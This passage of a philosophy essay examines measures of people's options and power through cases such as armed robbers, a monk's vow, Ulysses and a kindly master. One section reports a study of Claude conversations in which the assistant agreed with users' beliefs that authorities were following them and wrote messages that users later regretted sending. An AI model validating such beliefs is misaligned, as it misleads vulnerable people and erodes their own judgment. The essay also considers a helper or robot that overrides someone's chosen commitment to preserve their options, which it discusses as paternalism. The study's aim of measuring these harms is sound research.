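| What the helper provides | Holders gain | Others lose | Gains minus losses | Valuable options only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gun, to a man who will extort money from ten shopkeepers | 2 | 10 | −8 | −10 |
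| Guns, to a gang of five who will extort money from one shopkeeper | 5 | 3 | +2 | −3 |
| A spyhole, to a man whose neighbour will never find out | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A hammer, to a man who will split pebbles for no reason | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Both approaches condemn arming the lone extortionist. But if we subtract losses from gains, arming the gang is good and a police officer who disarms it does harm, because there are more robbers than victims.

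A defender of subtraction can give more weight to people who have little power left. Suppose five robbers and a shopkeeper each start with 3 bits, and the guns raise each robber to 4 and drop the shopkeeper to 0. Heitzig and Potham's group score (with *ξ* = 1) then falls from 0.42 to −0.39, so the guns count as harmful. The score is less reliable when many robbers each take a little. If twenty robbers each go from 3 bits to 4 and the shopkeeper drops only to 2, it rises from −1.39 to −0.58, so the guns count as an improvement.

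Raz's approach gives the right answer about the gang, whatever its size. But immoral options may sometimes have value for the person who has them. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses the painter Paul Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's telling abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall accepts that this was immoral, but argues that the chance to go was still good for Gauguin, because he had built his life around his art. Wall calls such options "vital", meaning that a person needs them to live the life he has chosen. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also finds it too strong to say that bad options don't matter.

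Wall agrees with Raz about options that are merely worthless, such as splitting pebbles. He makes a small exception because turning down a worthless option can be part of choosing a good one.

Wall separates an *interest* in an option from a *claim* to it. Gauguin has an interest in being able to leave, but nobody has a claim to treat others wrongly. A helper who pays for Gauguin's passage therefore serves his interest but may still wrong his wife and children. This seems the best way to describe the case. But to apply it, we need to know what Gauguin owes his family, and we can't learn that by measuring his options or theirs.

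### The monk and the mast

People often want fewer options. Suppose a young man could live in any of sixteen ways, which is 4 bits of choice. If he takes a binding vow to stay in a monastery for life, he has one way left, which is 0 bits. A helper who judged actions by the number of options he had each year would have a reason to stop him.

The count changes if we treat the vow itself as an option, because a life irrevocably given to God is different from one in which he merely never leaves. He then has seventeen options before he takes the vow, or 4.09 bits, and a helper who makes such vows impossible reduces them to sixteen. Wall similarly holds that making binding commitments is an important way to lead one's life on one's own terms. His example is marriage between equals, which restricts what both partners can do later but leaves them enough options to go on directing their lives.

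So whether to let him take the vow depends on when we measure his options. Heitzig and Potham's robot considers people's power at every later moment, so it has a reason to prevent the vow, much as it would withhold the pill that causes a permanent coma. Someone who counted options only at the moment of choosing would allow the vow.

Ulysses is an easier case. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Untying him would briefly give him more options, but he would soon die and have none. If he stays tied, he may later be able to sail to any of four harbours, which counts as 2 bits of options. A measure with a long enough horizon and a realistic model of his behaviour therefore favours keeping him tied. Wall uses the Sirens to show that a tempting option can make a person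 less able to carry out his own plans.

The monk gets no such return. His vow costs him options now and for the rest of his life, and he wants it anyway.

### Is it paternalism to protect someone's options?

Paternalism means interfering with a person against her will for her own good. Someone who bribes the abbot to turn the young man away, so that the young man keeps his options, is a paternalist. He overrides the young man's decision for the young man's own good. He may not see himself as a paternalist, because he has no opinion about how other people should live, but he differs from other paternalists only in thinking that the good consists of having options.

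He would be more justified in keeping a room and a job ready in case the monk changed his mind, because that wouldn't interfere with the monk's decision. But adding a way back sometimes takes something else away. Where the law allows divorce, for example, a couple who want a marriage that nobody can dissolve cannot have one. New options can also burden people who never use them, as Dworkin argued.

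Mill opposed paternalism but made a famous exception in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. The usual reason for respecting a man's choice is his liberty, but by selling himself he gives up all later use of it. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery goes further than his example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, an onlooker may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the onlooker should warn him and let him decide. A man who sells himself may know exactly what he is doing, so the bridge example doesn't explain why the law may stop him.

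One explanation for the exception is that liberty over a whole life matters more than one exercise of it. This fits a measure that adds up options over time, but it seems to count against the monk's vow as well. Another is that refusing to enforce a contract interferes with nobody. The man can go on obeying his master as long as he likes, and the state just won't force him back if he stops. Under the same rule, the monk could take his vow and leave if he lost his faith. This protects his options without anyone overruling him, though it denies him a legally enforceable vow.

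Wall finds a related tension in what Mill wrote about Mormon polygamy. Mill assumed that the women entered these marriages freely, yet he compared the marriages to chains. Wall distinguishes a life in which a person keeps making her own decisions from one that she once chose freely, whatever it became. He thinks that continuing to make one's own decisions matters for well-being, because a woman who chooses an unfree life still loses something. This can be true even if nobody is entitled to prevent her choice.

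### People who let an AI system decide

Some people regularly ask someone else to choose for them, without giving up their options for good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful versions of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

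- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgments are not true to her own values
- her actions don't fit her values.

This definition depends on outcomes, unlike every measure of ability so far. If a woman who wants to save a forest asks an assistant to write to the council for her, and the letter doesn't express her view, she is disempowered even though she could have written a better one herself. The traveller who forgets how to read maps because she has a navigator is not disempowered if she still gets where she wants to go. Neither is a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values. The paper does not apply the definition quite consistently, since it also states that what matters is a person's capacity to perceive, judge and respond.

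A conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
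| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential for harm was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent). In some of the worst cases, the assistant agreed with users who believed the authorities were following them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some of these users regretted it, and one of the paper's summaries includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people often don't come back to report regret.

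The paper also examined more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that ratings may capture short-term preferences, so training assistants on them may encourage exchanges that people later regret. They also suggest that people may instead have a robust desire to defer.

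If people really want to defer, an assistant that keeps handing decisions back to them protects their options against their will. Sharma and colleagues define deference as disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that aren't the person's own. They don't treat it as disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

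The ratings can't show which reading is right, but one fits some cases better than the other. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs also scored above the average. A desire to defer explains why someone would want another person to choose her dinner or write her letter, but not why she would want to be misled, so here it is more likely that she didn't notice. Conversations in which users had acted against their values scored well below the average, which seems to support the explanation from regret. But the model classified those conversations partly by the regret that users expressed, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. It would be more informative to ask people a month later whether they were glad that the assistant had decided for them.

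### Lies and broken promises

Sharma's definition counts a lie as disempowering if someone believes it, while the ability measures count it only if it changes what that person can do. Many lies don't change what people can do.

Suppose a dying woman's friend promises to publish her poems, which nobody else knows about. After her death, he burns them to save himself the trouble. She has no abilities left to lose and no one else's have changed, but most people would still say that he wronged her.

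The usual reply is that broken promises generally reduce trust, and people who can't trust each other can achieve less, but this doesn't apply to him because he has kept his betrayal secret. A better reply is to count the survival of her poems among her goals. While she was alive, his promise seemed to put that goal within her reach, and his betrayal means it never was. But if it was one goal among a thousand or so, it would count for as little as Marta's pain did. The time he saved by not looking for a publisher could easily add more than that to his own total.

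Wall discusses a similar problem with threats. A stranger tells a driver that her car will probably be damaged if she parks in a certain place. He might be threatening to damage it himself or warning her about building work overhead. She loses the same parking space either way, but only the threat gives her a reason for resentment, even if she never wanted to park there. Wall concludes that wrongful interference is bad not only because of the options it removes.

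He does think a threat can make the remaining options worse, because a person then has to use them while still affected by someone who has mistreated her. This effect is large when the threat comes from a husband or an employer but very small when it comes from a stranger, so it can't explain why a stranger's threat is wrong.

### One person for the options of five

Five patients will die unless they receive new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy visitor. Suppose each living person has 10 bits of power and a dead person has none. Killing the visitor preserves 50 bits and destroys 10.

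Giving priority to the powerless doesn't help the visitor. If we count the dead as people with no power, Heitzig and Potham's group score is about −2.3 if the five die and almost 0 if the visitor dies. Their measure protects a person's last choice against modest gains to others, but each of the five also stands to lose his, and they outnumber the visitor. Making the measure more averse to inequality doesn't change this.

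One could instead count the killing itself as part of the outcome, as Sen's goal rights system does. Nozick rejects this approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations. The table uses an assumed value of 50 bits of harm for a killing, in addition to the abilities it destroys.

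| The act, compared with doing nothing | Abilities only | Abilities and rights in the outcome | Rights as constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one to save five patients | +40 | −10 | Forbidden |
| Kill one to save ten patients | +90 | +40 | Forbidden |
| Kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two | +10 | +60 | Forbidden |

Whatever figure we choose for a killing, enough patients will outweigh it. In the last row, counting rights strengthens the case for killing, because one violation is better than two. Sen would avoid that, as he does in Donna's case, by letting the ranking depend on who is judging.

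Nozick's reason for constraints is that people live separate lives. A man who has an operation accepts pain now for a benefit that he himself receives later. If the surgeon kills the visitor for the sake of the patients, he uses one person to benefit five others, and there is no larger person, made up of all six, who gains on balance.

Critics are puzzled that someone who thinks killing is so terrible would refuse to kill once to prevent two killings. Nozick answers that a constraint is a limit on how each person may be treated, not a goal of making such treatment as common as possible. This answer is coherent and fits what most people think about the surgeon, but it is harder to accept if one death would save a million people. Nozick leaves open whether constraints still hold when following them would be catastrophic.

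A measure of ability can still help define what the constraints forbid. London and Heidari's conditions work this way, since a gain to someone else doesn't make up for failing one person. We can use the measure to judge when someone has lost too much, but the rule that nobody may impose such a loss for other people's benefit needs a separate justification.

### The kindly master

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit says the Romans explained freedom using the example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. They considered her unfree simply because she had a master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defends this idea, which Pettit calls freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is free to the extent that she is secure in a standard range of choices, whatever other people want her to do. The slave has none of this security, however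 much latitude her master allows.

The slave may have many options today, so simply counting them would miss what is wrong. The obvious fix is to account for the chance that the master changes his mind. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) explains that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer do this by weighting future options by the probability that nobody will interfere. They also count only options that a person can have together. If the slave may speak her mind but will be whipped for it, she can't both speak and stay unhurt. The measure therefore reflects her need to keep her master in a good mood.

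It can also reflect the difficulty of making plans. In Boccacci's example, a slave can have lunch and then coffee, for a total benefit of 20, or coffee and then lunch, for 17. But her master may call her away before the second. Lunch alone is worth 5 and coffee alone 7, so she should have coffee first if she thinks the chance of still being free later is below 40 per cent. If he doesn't call, she has lost 3 units of benefit even though he never interfered. Boccacci points out that this loss shrinks as a slave learns to predict her master.

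These repairs capture the risk of interference and its side effects, but they fail when the risk is tiny. Suppose the slave has sixteen options, or 4 bits, and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of them this year, which gives an expected 3.96 bits. If her master freed her, she would be poor and have four options, or 2 bits, so by this measure freeing her would harm her. Boccacci accepts that such cases are possible.

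We could instead count only the options that nobody can take away with impunity, as Pettit's emphasis on legal security suggests. If we counted only the options that nobody is able to take away at all, almost everybody would score zero, because a large enough group of neighbours could overpower them.

| Person | Weighted by risk | Nobody could remove | Nobody could remove with impunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
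| Slave of a kindly master | 3.96 | 0 | 0 |
| The same woman, freed but poor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Citizen whose neighbours would go to prison for attacking her | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Villager who lives near a gentle giant | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column ranks the slave below the freed woman, as Pettit would want. The villager comes from Kramer's example of a giant who could easily rule the village but hates the thought of interfering with anyone, and moves to some distant hills. Kramer thinks it is absurd to say that the giant makes the villagers unfree. The last column also gives a slave with a kind master the same score as one whose master beats her every day, so it can't replace the risk-weighted measure.

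Boccacci's solution is that domination can make someone's freedom less valuable without changing how much of it they have. A free citizen's liberties help give her a recognised status and support her self-respect, but the slave's can't, because she has them only by her master's permission. Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit is answering, also doubts that the complaint against domination is about freedom. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that it is about being placed beneath another person.

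Kolodny's account explains the difference between the master and the giant better than predicting whether each will interfere does. Both could do as they liked, but only the master belongs to a system that gives him authority over the slave and treats her as his inferior. Even if it were certain that he would never change his mind, and her options were therefore safe, she would still have a reason to object.

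### What a better measure can repair

To test whether a better measure could handle a case, we can imagine a judge who knows what everyone can do in each outcome, and for how long, but not who did what to whom. She could reject arming the gang of five by giving more weight to the shopkeeper's loss, and approve Ulysses' ropes by looking further ahead. She could also see that a slave with an unpredictable master has insecure options.

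She might record the monk's vow as an option and work out how much he loses by it, but these figures don't determine whether he or his helper is entitled to decide. To settle his case, she needs a principle about consent.

In the remaining cases, the judge could not even tell that anything wrong had happened. A fire could have destroyed the poems. The visitor could have died in an accident, leaving his organs to the five patients. A kindly employer and a kindly master might leave a woman with the same options for the rest of her life. To recognise the wrongs, the judge would need to know about promises, killings and ownership, and to have principles that explain why they matter.
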